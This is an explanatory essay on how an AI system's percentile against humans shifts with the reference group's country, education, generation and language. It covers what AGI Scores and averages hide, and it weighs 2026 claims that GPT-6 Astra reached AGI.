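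## Allowing for differences in education, language and culture

When an AI system's abilities fall within the human range, its score depends on which people the evaluator compares it with and which questions she asks. People's results vary greatly with schooling, country and generation, so two careful evaluators can give the same system very different scores.

### Schooling and country

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65, usually in an official language of their country, and scores them on scales from 0 to 500. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives results for 31 countries and regions. The average across the OECD was 260 points in literacy (standard deviation 55) and 263 in numeracy (standard deviation 58). Finland had the highest average in both and Chile the lowest.

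Education makes a large difference to literacy scores. Across countries, adults who didn't finish upper secondary school averaged about 207 points, those who did averaged about 250, and those with tertiary education (university or other higher education) averaged 283. But scores also differ widely between countries. Finns who stopped after upper secondary school averaged 288, more than tertiary-educated adults in 19 of the 31 countries and regions. Tertiary-educated Chileans averaged 249, less than adults with only an upper secondary education in 17 others.

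In reading, Finland's tertiary-educated adults averaged 314, 65 points above Chile's. That is about twice the average gap between people with tertiary education and people who only finished secondary school. The country where someone studied can therefore matter more to their reading score than whether they have a degree. A "well-educated adult" is a vague standard if no country is specified, even if everyone agrees that it means someone who went to university.

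A degree also doesn't guarantee that someone reads well. According to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, 13% of tertiary-educated adults can at best find a piece of information in a short text. Only 60% reach Level 3, where people can interpret and evaluate long or complex texts, so 40% would fail if an evaluator made Level 3 the pass mark for reading. In Finland and Japan, fewer than 20% would fail.

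To see what this does to percentiles, imagine an AI system that scores 260 in both literacy and numeracy. If scores follow a normal curve in each country, with the OECD's standard deviations, its percentiles are roughly:

| Reference country | Average literacy | System's percentile | Average numeracy | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 296 | 26th | 294 | 28th |
| Japan | 289 | 30th | 291 | 30th |
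| Singapore | 255 | 54th | 274 | 40th |
| United States | 258 | 51st | 249 | 58th |
| Chile | 218 | 78th | 214 | 79th |

The system is well below the median in Finland and well above it in Chile. The reference country also changes the system's relative strengths. Its numeracy ranks higher than its literacy among Americans but lower among Singaporeans. We can't tell from the raw scores which is right, because the two scales use different units. The OECD warns against concluding that somebody with 240 points in literacy and 260 in numeracy is better at numeracy. Percentiles make the two scores comparable, but only relative to a particular group of people.

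Burnell and colleagues don't name a country for their sample, so two evaluators could follow their protocol exactly, sample people from different countries, and disagree about a system's greatest weakness.

### What a year of schooling adds

People with more education do better on tests partly because schools teach useful skills and partly because people who already do well tend to stay in education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, tried to isolate the first effect. They combined 142 estimates, covering more than 600,000 people, from three kinds of study:

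| Comparison | Average gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| People who had similar scores when younger but then spent different lengths of time in education | 1.2 IQ points |
| People affected by a change in the law that kept pupils in school longer, and people who weren't | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

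IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15 points, so even the largest of these gains is about a third of a standard deviation.

The figure of 5.2 comes from children aged about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points). The figure of 2.1 applies to people who would otherwise have left school as soon as the law allowed. For a reference group of graduates, the most relevant figure is 1.2, which is probably too high.

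Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, explain why studies can overstate how much university raises test scores. A childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so comparing people with the same childhood score doesn't fully remove the advantage of those who went on to university, and the usual calculation credits the rest to university. They reanalysed data on British people born in 1970, allowing for this error and for an adult test that couldn't distinguish well between the most able. They estimated a gain of 0.4 points from a year of higher education, compared with about 1 point in typical studies.

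If the gains from each year add up, which nobody has established, four years of university would raise IQ by 4.8 points on the first estimate and 1.6 on the second. Someone who didn't go to university, but would have scored at the graduate median if she had, would then be at the 37th or 46th percentile among graduates. The literacy gap between adults with tertiary and upper secondary education is much larger, at 0.6 standard deviations. Literacy isn't the same as IQ, but the comparison suggests that much of graduates' lead comes from who goes to university.

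A percentile only ranks scores, so it doesn't depend on why graduates score higher. But the reason does affect how to interpret a system outscoring them. If education mainly teaches specific skills, the system may only have learned the same skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether education improves general ability, because nearly all the studies they reviewed used separate tests rather than a measure of what the tests have in common.

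### Pattern puzzles across countries and decades

Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices reflect differences in schooling and culture, even though the test contains no words and requires no facts. Brouwers, Van de Vijver and Van Hemert (2009), in *Variation in Raven's Progressive Matrices scores across time and place*, analysed results from 244,316 people in 45 countries, published between 1944 and 2003. Scores were independently related to how far education had spread in a country, how much schooling the people tested had, and the year of publication.

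The rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* puts the average gain per decade at three to four points for solving unfamiliar problems and two points for acquired knowledge. At three to four points per decade, pattern-puzzle scores rise by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points, in about 20 years.

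Suppose an evaluator tests a group of people on pattern puzzles and finds that an AI system scores exactly at their mean. On a normal curve, that puts the system at the 50th percentile. Twenty years later, she tests a new group, whose mean is half a standard deviation higher, with the same spread. The old system's Z score is now:

Z = (old mean − new mean) / standard deviation = −0.5

This corresponds to the 31st percentile, though the system's answers are the same. The system would also lose its induction points in the AGI Score, because those points start at the 50th percentile.

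The same change matters even more at the top of the scale. A system at the 99th percentile of the first group would be at about the 97th of the second, so the share of people who outscore it would more than triple, from 1% to 3.4%.

A system's percentile can depend on the country the norms come from, as well as the decade. Average literacy is 258 points in the United States and 284 in Sweden, a gap of almost half a standard deviation. A system that reads as well as the average American would therefore be at about the 32nd percentile in Sweden.

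Scores don't always rise. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports falling scores on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, and researchers have found stagnation or decline in several other countries. In the countries that took part in both rounds of the Survey of Adult Skills, average literacy among people aged 25 to 64 fell by 9 points in about a decade. A system that matched the average adult in the first round would have risen to about the 56th percentile by the second without improving, because people read less well.

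Reference groups defined by education also become less selective as more people join them. Between 2000 and 2021, the share of people aged 25 to 34 with tertiary education rose from 27% to 48% in OECD countries. Literacy fell by 19 points among adults without upper secondary education, 12 among those with it, and 9 among the tertiary-educated. The overall fall was no more than 9 points because more adults had moved into the better-educated groups. The OECD notes that rising education levels still didn't make up for the loss of skills.

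### What the differences mean

Researchers disagree about whether rising test scores reflect greater ability. From 1909 to 2013, scores for solving unfamiliar problems rose by about 35 IQ points worldwide. Taken literally, this means the average person in 1909 would score 65 by 2013 standards, lower than about 99% of people. It is hard to believe that people once reasoned so badly. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that younger generations do better on these tests but are not necessarily "smarter".

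If scores rose because general ability improved, the largest gains should appear on the tests that reflect it best. *To g or Not to g?* examined results from 1,187 children, collected between 1957 and 1999, and found that gains didn't closely follow this pattern. Non-verbal scores rose more than expected and verbal scores less. Non-verbal scores rose faster when the researchers compared versions of the test, but verbal scores rose faster when they compared birth cohorts. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose from 2005 to 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened, so a person's result on one test became a poorer guide to their results on the others.

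Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. *Raven's test performance of sub-Saharan Africans*, a review of published results, found that Raven's puzzles gave about as consistent results in Africa as in Western countries and predicted other outcomes about as well. But scores there agreed relatively poorly with other ability tests and were relatively weak indicators of general intelligence. A low average in an African country is therefore poor evidence that people there reason badly.

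A score that means different things in different countries or generations may well mean something different again for a language model, which adds to the doubts about comparing people with machines.

### Who takes the test

Cultural differences affect a norm-referenced score mainly through the people chosen for comparison. Psychologists call the usual participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan used the term in a 2010 paper, *The weirdest people in the world?*, which Romero and colleagues cite to support the point that research relies too heavily on these unusual groups. AI researchers often use even narrower samples, such as the graduate students who set some of the pass marks in the 2025 definition.

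A sample can be biased even if everyone in it comes from the right country. In the invented example at the start, a system was at the 40th percentile among graduates, the 83rd among other adults and the 70th overall, because 30% of adults were graduates. If the evaluator had relied on volunteers and 60% of them had been graduates, she would have put the system at the 57th percentile:

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 83 = 57

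She can correct this by weighting each group by its true share of the population, which brings the result back to the 70th percentile. This takes almost no extra work if she has recorded people's education. But it works only if the graduates who volunteer resemble other graduates, and it can't help with groups she hasn't tested.

Romero and colleagues try to fill such gaps by asking language models how the rest of humanity would do. They acknowledge that the models lean towards Western and English-speaking cultures, and say that the models' errors grow with cultural distance.

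Their evidence comes from the two clusters of countries in the TIMSS school tests. The models ranked the questions by difficulty fairly well for the cluster that included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. Their ranking was almost useless for the cluster that included Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia.

However, the average size of the errors hardly differed between the clusters, at 13.8 and 15.1 percentage points. The worse cluster also contained Korea, Singapore and Finland, a rich Western country. Romero and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged the order in which schools there teach each topic. They also grouped the countries by the models' results and then interpreted the difference as cultural, without measuring cultural distance separately. Their results show that the models do well for several English-speaking countries and badly for a varied group of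 others, but not that errors increase steadily with cultural distance.

### What the test asks

For a fixed standard, culture enters mainly through the questions. A pass mark of 85% stays the same whoever else takes the test, but a question about American television will be easier for Americans. The 2025 definition contains many items that favour people who know English or grew up in the United States:

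| Ability | Example or requirement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors in English; working out the missing letter in "do_r" | 10 |
| Speech recognition | Transcribing English audiobooks | 4 |
| Recognising speech sounds | Saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 1 |
| Word fluency | Listing English palindromes | 1 |
| History | A 5 on two AP exams from European, US, world and art history | 2 |
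| Culture | Naming the president of the United States; recognising a famous person | 2 |

The first four rows are worth 16 points. A Brazilian professor who knows only Portuguese would lose all of them, so she could score at most 84%, even if somebody translated the other questions for her. She would probably know who the American president is, and she could avoid the US history exam by passing world history and art history. But even a deep knowledge of Brazilian literature or politics would earn her very few points.

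Some cultural assumptions are harder to spot. To earn the commonsense points, an AI must score over 80% on a set of moral questions, and people from different societies may well disagree with the official answers. Similarly, ToMBench's researchers wrote its everyday social situations and decided how the characters would feel.

Some of the material isn't American. The deduction questions come from China's civil service examination, and one pass mark for theory of mind comes from students who took a test in Chinese. The standard therefore doesn't describe a typical educated adult from any one country.

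Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the bias in their examples and suggest that future researchers adapt them to other languages and cultures. But the bias mostly helps today's AI systems. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for reading and writing and all 4 for speech recognition, and it would have earned them even if it had been useless in Swahili.

Whether testing in only one language is a flaw depends on the claim. Many well-educated people know only one language, so a system shouldn't need several to match them. A fair rule would accept mastery of any one language. The 2025 definition comes close to that rule but in practice requires English. Burnell and colleagues define their ten faculties without reference to any particular language, so an evaluator could write the tasks in Hindi and test Hindi speakers. Under either definition, someone who wants to know whether a system will be useful in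 Kenya needs to test it in Swahili, because its results in English or Hindi don't show how well it works in Swahili.

### Separate norms for each group

Test publishers often provide separate norms for different groups, such as the Wechsler test's norms for different ages. These are useful for testing people because they compare each person with others in a similar situation. A psychologist may want to know whether a 75-year-old woman's memory is unusually poor for her age, rather than whether she remembers less than a student.

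An AI system has no age, nationality or schooling, so it belongs to none of these groups. The evaluator has to choose norms that suit the question. For example, a Finnish school considering an AI tutor should look at results for Finns, because the OECD average would set too low a standard.

The main drawback of separate norms is the expense of recruiting people. Testing 1,000 people in each of 31 countries, at $50 per person, would cost $1.55 million before translation. Separate norms also let companies choose flattering comparisons. A company could advertise the system in the table above as better than 78% of people without mentioning that those people were Chilean.

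Norms for a narrow group can also make a weak result sound respectable. Chilean adults who didn't finish upper secondary school average 162 points in literacy, which is below the 176 points where Level 1 begins. A system with that score would be average for that group but would struggle to find information in a short text.

### Translating and adapting the questions

Testing people in their own language keeps poor English from looking like poor reasoning. In the Survey of Adult Skills, foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents averaged 247 points in literacy if they spoke the country's language at home and 229 if they didn't. The two groups may also differ in schooling. But if an evaluator gives a reasoning test in a language that some people barely know, their scores will understate their reasoning ability, and the AI system's percentile will be too high.

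Leaving these people out causes the opposite problem, because it usually raises the human average and makes an AI system seem less able by comparison. In the survey's first round, the OECD excluded people who couldn't answer the background questions because of a language barrier. In the second, it gave such people a short interview in one of more than 40 languages and used their answers to estimate their skills.

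Some test questions can't simply be translated. A question that asks for the missing letter in "do_r" works only in English, so a Portuguese test needs a different question, which may be easier or harder. Evaluators therefore have to try out new questions on people and link the two versions using questions that work in both. The link is never exact. When the OECD updated its own tests, it took about a third of the new version's questions from the previous one and still had to allow for a linking error of about 3.3 points in literacy.

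Questions about culture are hard to adapt for an AI system because it doesn't have a country. For people, a translator can replace "Who is the president of the United States?" with a question about the leader of their own country. An evaluator could assign the AI system a country, or ask it about many countries, which would require more knowledge than most people have.

### Finding questions that favour one group

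Evaluators can also look for questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group. They compare how often people from two groups who got the same total score answer each question correctly. Suppose that, among people who got 30 out of 40 on a reasoning test, 80% of Americans but only 50% of Indians solved a puzzle about baseball. The puzzle probably depends on knowing the rules of baseball, so the evaluator should replace it.

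Checking questions for bias in this way requires enough people at each level of ability in both groups. Even if all 200 questions on a test are fair, about ten will look biased by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Removing biased questions can also remove too much, since a history test with no questions that favour anyone's country would leave out most of history.

A more serious limit is that the check can't detect a disadvantage that affects every question equally. If people in one country have never taken a timed test on a computer, they may score too low on every question. Matching them with others who have the same total score hides this, because no single question stands out.

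Evaluators therefore also need to check measurement invariance for the test as a whole. *Inductive reasoning in Zambia, Turkey, and the Netherlands* (van de Vijver, 2002) did this for reasoning tests given to pupils. The strictest requirement is that a pupil who scores 20 in Zambia has the same ability as one who scores 20 in the Netherlands. Unless the scores meet this requirement, evaluators can't rank people from different countries in a single distribution. Separate national norms require less, because they compare each person only with others from the same country. A world percentile is therefore much harder to justify than a national one, even with a perfect sample of humanity.

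### Reporting several groups at once

An evaluator who records each person's country, schooling, age and first language can calculate an AI system's percentile within each group from the same test results. This is the cheapest remedy, and it shows readers how much the choice of group matters. The choice matters little if the system is between the 65th and 70th percentiles in every group, but a single percentile would be misleading if the results range from the 26th to the 78th.

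Separate norms for each country are less precise than pooled norms. A sample of 1,000 people from ten countries has only about 100 from each, which gives a percentile near the median a standard error of about five points. Separate norms also let companies quote whichever result they like best, so evaluators should name the main reference group before they test the system.

Evaluators should also publish each person's score, with names removed, along with the date and language of the test. Other researchers could then calculate results for groups the evaluators didn't consider, or correct the sample when better population figures become available.

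## Reading a claim that a system matches human ability

Anyone who says that an AI system matches a well-educated adult implies that such an adult would meet the same standard, but usually nobody has checked. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, have published AGI Scores for two AI systems but for no person. Before looking at a system's results, a reader should ask whether a real educated adult would get full marks.

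Fortune (2026) described GPT-5's score of 57% as "falling far short" of a well-educated adult. The score shows only that GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100%, and well-educated adults would average below 100% too. In speed, for example, GPT-5 earned 3 points out of 10, but well-educated adults would average only about 5, because each point requires at least average speed. No human data is needed to conclude that GPT-5 falls far short in long-term memory storage, because it scored zero and any healthy adult remembers something of yesterday.

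### Why few people pass everything

Suppose that evaluators give a group of well-educated adults ten tests, one for each ability, and set each pass mark at the group's median. Half of the group passes any given test. As with DeepMind's ten faculties, about 0.1% pass all ten if the abilities are unrelated, but 1/11, or about 9%, do if the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities.

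To prove the 1/11 result, write a person's score on ability *i*, in standard deviations from the mean, as:

*X*ᵢ = (*G* + *E*ᵢ) / √2

*G* affects all ten abilities, and each *E*ᵢ affects only one. All eleven are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which gives every pair of abilities a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on ability *i* when *G* is greater than −*E*ᵢ, so she is above the median on all ten when *G* is greater than all of −*E*₁ to −*E*₁₀. Because the distribution is symmetric about zero, *G* and these ten numbers are also eleven independent draws from it. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that she is above the median on all ten abilities is 1/11.

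*G* is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so the number of abilities on which a person is above the median is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. If each test were worth 10%, well-educated adults would average 50%, and only one in 11 would score 100%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 0.3, about 4% of people are above the median on all ten abilities, and if it is 0.7, about 17% are. The correlations are probably lower among graduates than among all adults, because universities select people partly for these abilities, which narrows the range.

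On these assumptions, only about 9% of well-educated adults would match or exceed the median well-educated adult on all ten abilities. "Matching a well-educated adult" can therefore mean reaching the typical level in every ability, or only being as capable as some real adult, whose weaknesses the system could share.

An evaluator could test the second meaning by comparing the system's weakest ability with each person's weakest ability. If abilities correlate at 0.5, half of all adults have at least one ability below the 14th percentile. A system whose worst result was at the 20th percentile would have a milder weakness than most people. A system that stores nothing in long-term memory would fail, because that weakness is far outside the human range.

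In DeepMind's second profile, a system is above the median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues write that it can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample", which is true of each faculty separately. But by the same calculation, if a system were exactly at the median on all ten, only about 9% of people would score below it on every faculty, and the other 91% would beat it on at least one. The description of their third profile is more accurate. If a system were exactly at the 99th percentile on all ten, about 93% of people would score below it on every faculty, which is reasonably close to "almost anyone".

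An evaluator may reasonably want an AI system to have no weak abilities. People choose jobs that suit their strengths and have colleagues who make up for their weaknesses, whereas a company may sell the same system to millions of customers for every kind of work. An evaluator who sets this standard should say that most well-educated adults would not meet it.

### One system, several scores

Suppose a system outscores everyone in a sample of educated adults on eight of the ten abilities in the 2025 definition. It is at the 40th percentile in visual processing and scores below everyone in long-term memory storage. It also reaches every pass mark for the eight strong abilities and earns 4 points out of 10 for vision, the same vision score as GPT-5.

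The evaluator then compares the same results with a sample of all adults, including those with less schooling. This group averages half a standard deviation lower in visual processing, with the same spread, so the system's Z score for that ability rises from −0.25 to 0.25, or from the 40th percentile to the 60th.

| Ability | Among educated adults | Among all adults | AGI Score points |
|---|---|---|---|
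| Eight strong abilities | Above everyone | Above everyone | 80 out of 80 |
| Visual processing | 40th percentile | 60th percentile | 4 out of 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | Below everyone | Below everyone | 0 out of 10 |
| Total | None | None | 84% |

The AGI Score is 84% in both cases because its pass marks don't change with the comparison group. It would also be 84% if the system barely earned full marks on its eight strong abilities. Memory storage could take longer to fix than everything else put together, so the score doesn't mean that the system is 84% of the way to AGI in any practical sense.

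An evaluator could also average the ten percentiles. If "above everyone" counts as 100 and "below everyone" as 0, the average among educated adults is (8 × 100 + 40 + 0) / 10, which is 84 again, but only by coincidence. This average is misleading because it describes none of the ten abilities. The system outscores everyone on eight, 40% of people on vision, and nobody on memory storage.

An average of Z scores, similar to the method behind an IQ, makes the system look better still. Suppose that its eight strong abilities are 3.5 standard deviations above the mean for educated adults and its memory storage is 3.5 below:

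average Z score = (8 × 3.5 − 0.25 − 3.5) / 10 = 2.43

People's averages vary less than their scores on single abilities, because most people are good at some things and bad at others. With correlations of 0.5 between the ten abilities, the standard deviation of these averages is √((1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10), or 0.74. The system's average is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations above the average person's. Fewer than one educated adult in 1,000 would have a higher average, even though the system couldn't remember anything new the next day.

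All of the following headlines would be accurate:

- "AI beats every human tested on eight of ten mental abilities"
- "AI scores 84% on test of general intelligence"
- "AI worse than every human tested at forming memories"
- "AI has better overall average than 99.9% of graduates"

Comparing the system with all adults instead of educated adults raises the number of abilities above the median from eight to nine. Under the DeepMind framework, it has the first profile either way, because it is below the median in memory storage. If its developer fixed memory storage completely, its AGI Score would rise to 94%. The system would still have a faculty below the median for educated adults, so Burnell and colleagues would describe it as having significant weaknesses. But it would be above the median for all adults in everything. The developer could then announce that the system had no weaknesses, and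 readers would have to look up the comparison group to know why a rival evaluator disagreed.

Sample size also matters. If the evaluator tested only 100 educated adults, the 95% interval for the system's percentile in vision runs from about the 30th to the 50th. With 1,000, it runs from about the 37th to the 43rd. Only the larger sample shows clearly that the system's vision score is below the median.

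### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", adding, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

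When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks from The New Stack that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes. Brockman also said the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The term once had financial consequences, so both companies had a reason to care about its exact meaning.

Brockman came closest to describing a test in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He also predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That threshold depends on what people are willing to call AGI, not on how well they would do on a test themselves.

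Sources disagree about whether Brockman used a definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes OpenAI's definition to him, systems that are generally smarter than humans. The AGI Society found that he specified no definition. None of his quoted remarks mentions being smarter than humans, which supports the AGI Society's finding. Even if he had OpenAI's definition in mind, it leaves open which humans a system must be smarter than, and on how many abilities.

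Jensen Huang was more definite. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer* reports that he wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September and congratulated OpenAI. He didn't define AGI or compare the system with people. The Next Web notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and that Nvidia supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These interests are a good reason to ask for the evidence, though they don't make him wrong.

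Huang had already claimed in March that AGI had been achieved, but he used a different test, which was whether an AI could build a business worth $1 billion. Hardly any well-educated adults have done that, so an AI that failed this test could still be as capable as most graduates in every way.

#### Other verdicts on the same model

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the 2025 definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but rejected its ARC-AGI-3 results as proof of AGI. ARC Prize, which runs that test, didn't claim AGI either. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures only "a very specific part of AGI", how efficiently a system adapts to new problems. He said there will probably never be a single test for all of AGI.

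With the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus has also proposed a list of ten tasks, and an AI would have to complete at least eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of these look more like superintelligence than AGI. If so, passing would be strong evidence that an AI matches a well-educated adult, but an AI might match one and still fail.

Forrester, a consultancy, applied criteria that it had published in August 2025: self-learning, collaboration and building software tools. Setting the criteria in advance was good practice, but Forrester judged the results itself and didn't compare Astra with any group of people. Its label "competent" is unrelated to the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, which requires a system to reach the median of skilled adults.

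Applied to people, these standards turn out to be very different:

| Standard | Would a typical well-educated adult meet it? |
|---|---|
| Brockman: learns from the user and adapts | Yes |
| Huang in March: builds a $1 billion business | Almost certainly not |
| Huang in September: none given | Nobody can tell |
| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten tasks | Probably not |
| Forrester: learns, collaborates and builds software tools | Only if she can program |

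Brockman's standard is the easiest for people but may be hard for Astra. Forrester judged that what the model learned lasted only until the end of a run. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system remembers things by changing its weights or by writing notes in a scratchpad. Burnell and colleagues would agree, since they test what a whole system can do, not how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities and are wary of tasks that a system can solve through "compensatory strategies". Graders might therefore give the same system either no points or full marks for memory storage, depending on whether they regard notes as such a strategy.

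A system's level of performance and the breadth of its abilities are also separate questions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when AI systems began to use language. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the models of the time already qualified as AGI. GPT-4, one of the best of those models, scores only 27% under the 2025 definition. These verdicts are compatible because Agüera y Arcas counts only breadth, while the 2025 definition also requires a level of skill.

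### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the main tests and frameworks proposed for general intelligence. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so it set out what each test evaluates and what evidence existed for Astra instead of choosing one.

Proposals for testing whether a machine matches human ability go back to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Others include the Coffee Test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, the Robot Student Test, which requires it to earn a university degree, and Nilsson's Employment Test, which measures how many human jobs it could do. A typical well-educated adult would pass the Coffee Test and the Robot Student Test but couldn't do most jobs without training. More recent proposals include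 Morris and colleagues' levels, METR's time horizons and the tasks chosen by Marcus and Brundage.

The table cites evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain. The AGI Society also notes that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

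It warns against crediting Astra with work by other systems, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a more capable internal model. Judging one system by the combined achievements of several is like adding up the knowledge of several graduates, which Hendrycks and colleagues rule out for people.

Most of the results in the comparison are percentages of tasks completed. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working from a command line) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions). The exam score is the lowest but may be the most impressive, because a typical graduate could answer hardly any of the questions, whereas 72.6% on OSWorld might be above or below what an ordinary office worker would manage. Without results from people, we can't tell from these percentages whether Astra matches a well-educated adult.

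ARC Prize tested people on ARC-AGI-3, which makes it the clearest human comparison among Astra's headline results. The result supports the claim that Astra learns unfamiliar puzzle games more efficiently than the people who completed them, but it provides no evidence about hearing, general knowledge or remembering something for a week.

### No AGI Score after GPT-5

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for any model after GPT-5, including Astra, although a co-author of the definition took part in the argument about it. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, written by co-authors of the definition and published in AI Frontiers, discusses what sort of advance each weak area needs, from ordinary engineering to a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But it draws on where GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost points, so it doesn't show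 how newer models would score.

Readers can't work out Astra's score from its other results. They can only see where it had room to improve on GPT-5:

| Ability | Points GPT-5 missed |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Working memory | 6 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 |
| Visual processing | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 4 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 |
| General knowledge | 1 |

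If Astra still stored nothing in long-term memory, its score couldn't exceed 90%, however good its mathematics. Better results on new puzzles might raise its reasoning score, but reasoning accounts for only 3 of the 43 missing points.

Anyone could grade Astra by hand, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. The grader would need her own private pattern puzzles, human results for the speed tests and a way to simulate two days of experience for the memory tests. She should also regrade GPT-5 by the same rules so that the two totals are comparable. Because Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended so much on the software around it, she should say whether she tested the model alone or with OpenAI's tools for managing its memory.

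### What a report should state

A report that compares an AI system with people should give at least the following details:

1. **The people.** "Adults aged 25 to 64 in Canada with a university degree" is specific enough. "Humans" and "well-educated adults" are not.
2. **The sample.** How many people the evaluators tested, how they recruited them and in which year, and whether people and the AI system had the same instructions, time and tools.
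3. **The pass marks and their origin.** The mark for each ability, who chose it and on what evidence, and the share of the sample that reached it. The report should also give the share that reached every mark, since that may be less than a tenth.
4. **Results above the human range.** Whether scores stop at full marks, and on which abilities the system reached that limit or outscored everyone.
5. **The language.** Which language people and the AI system used, and which questions the evaluators translated or replaced.
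6. **The uncertainty.** An interval for each ability that allows for the choice of people, the choice of tasks and differences between runs, and, where graders used their judgement, how far two of them agreed.
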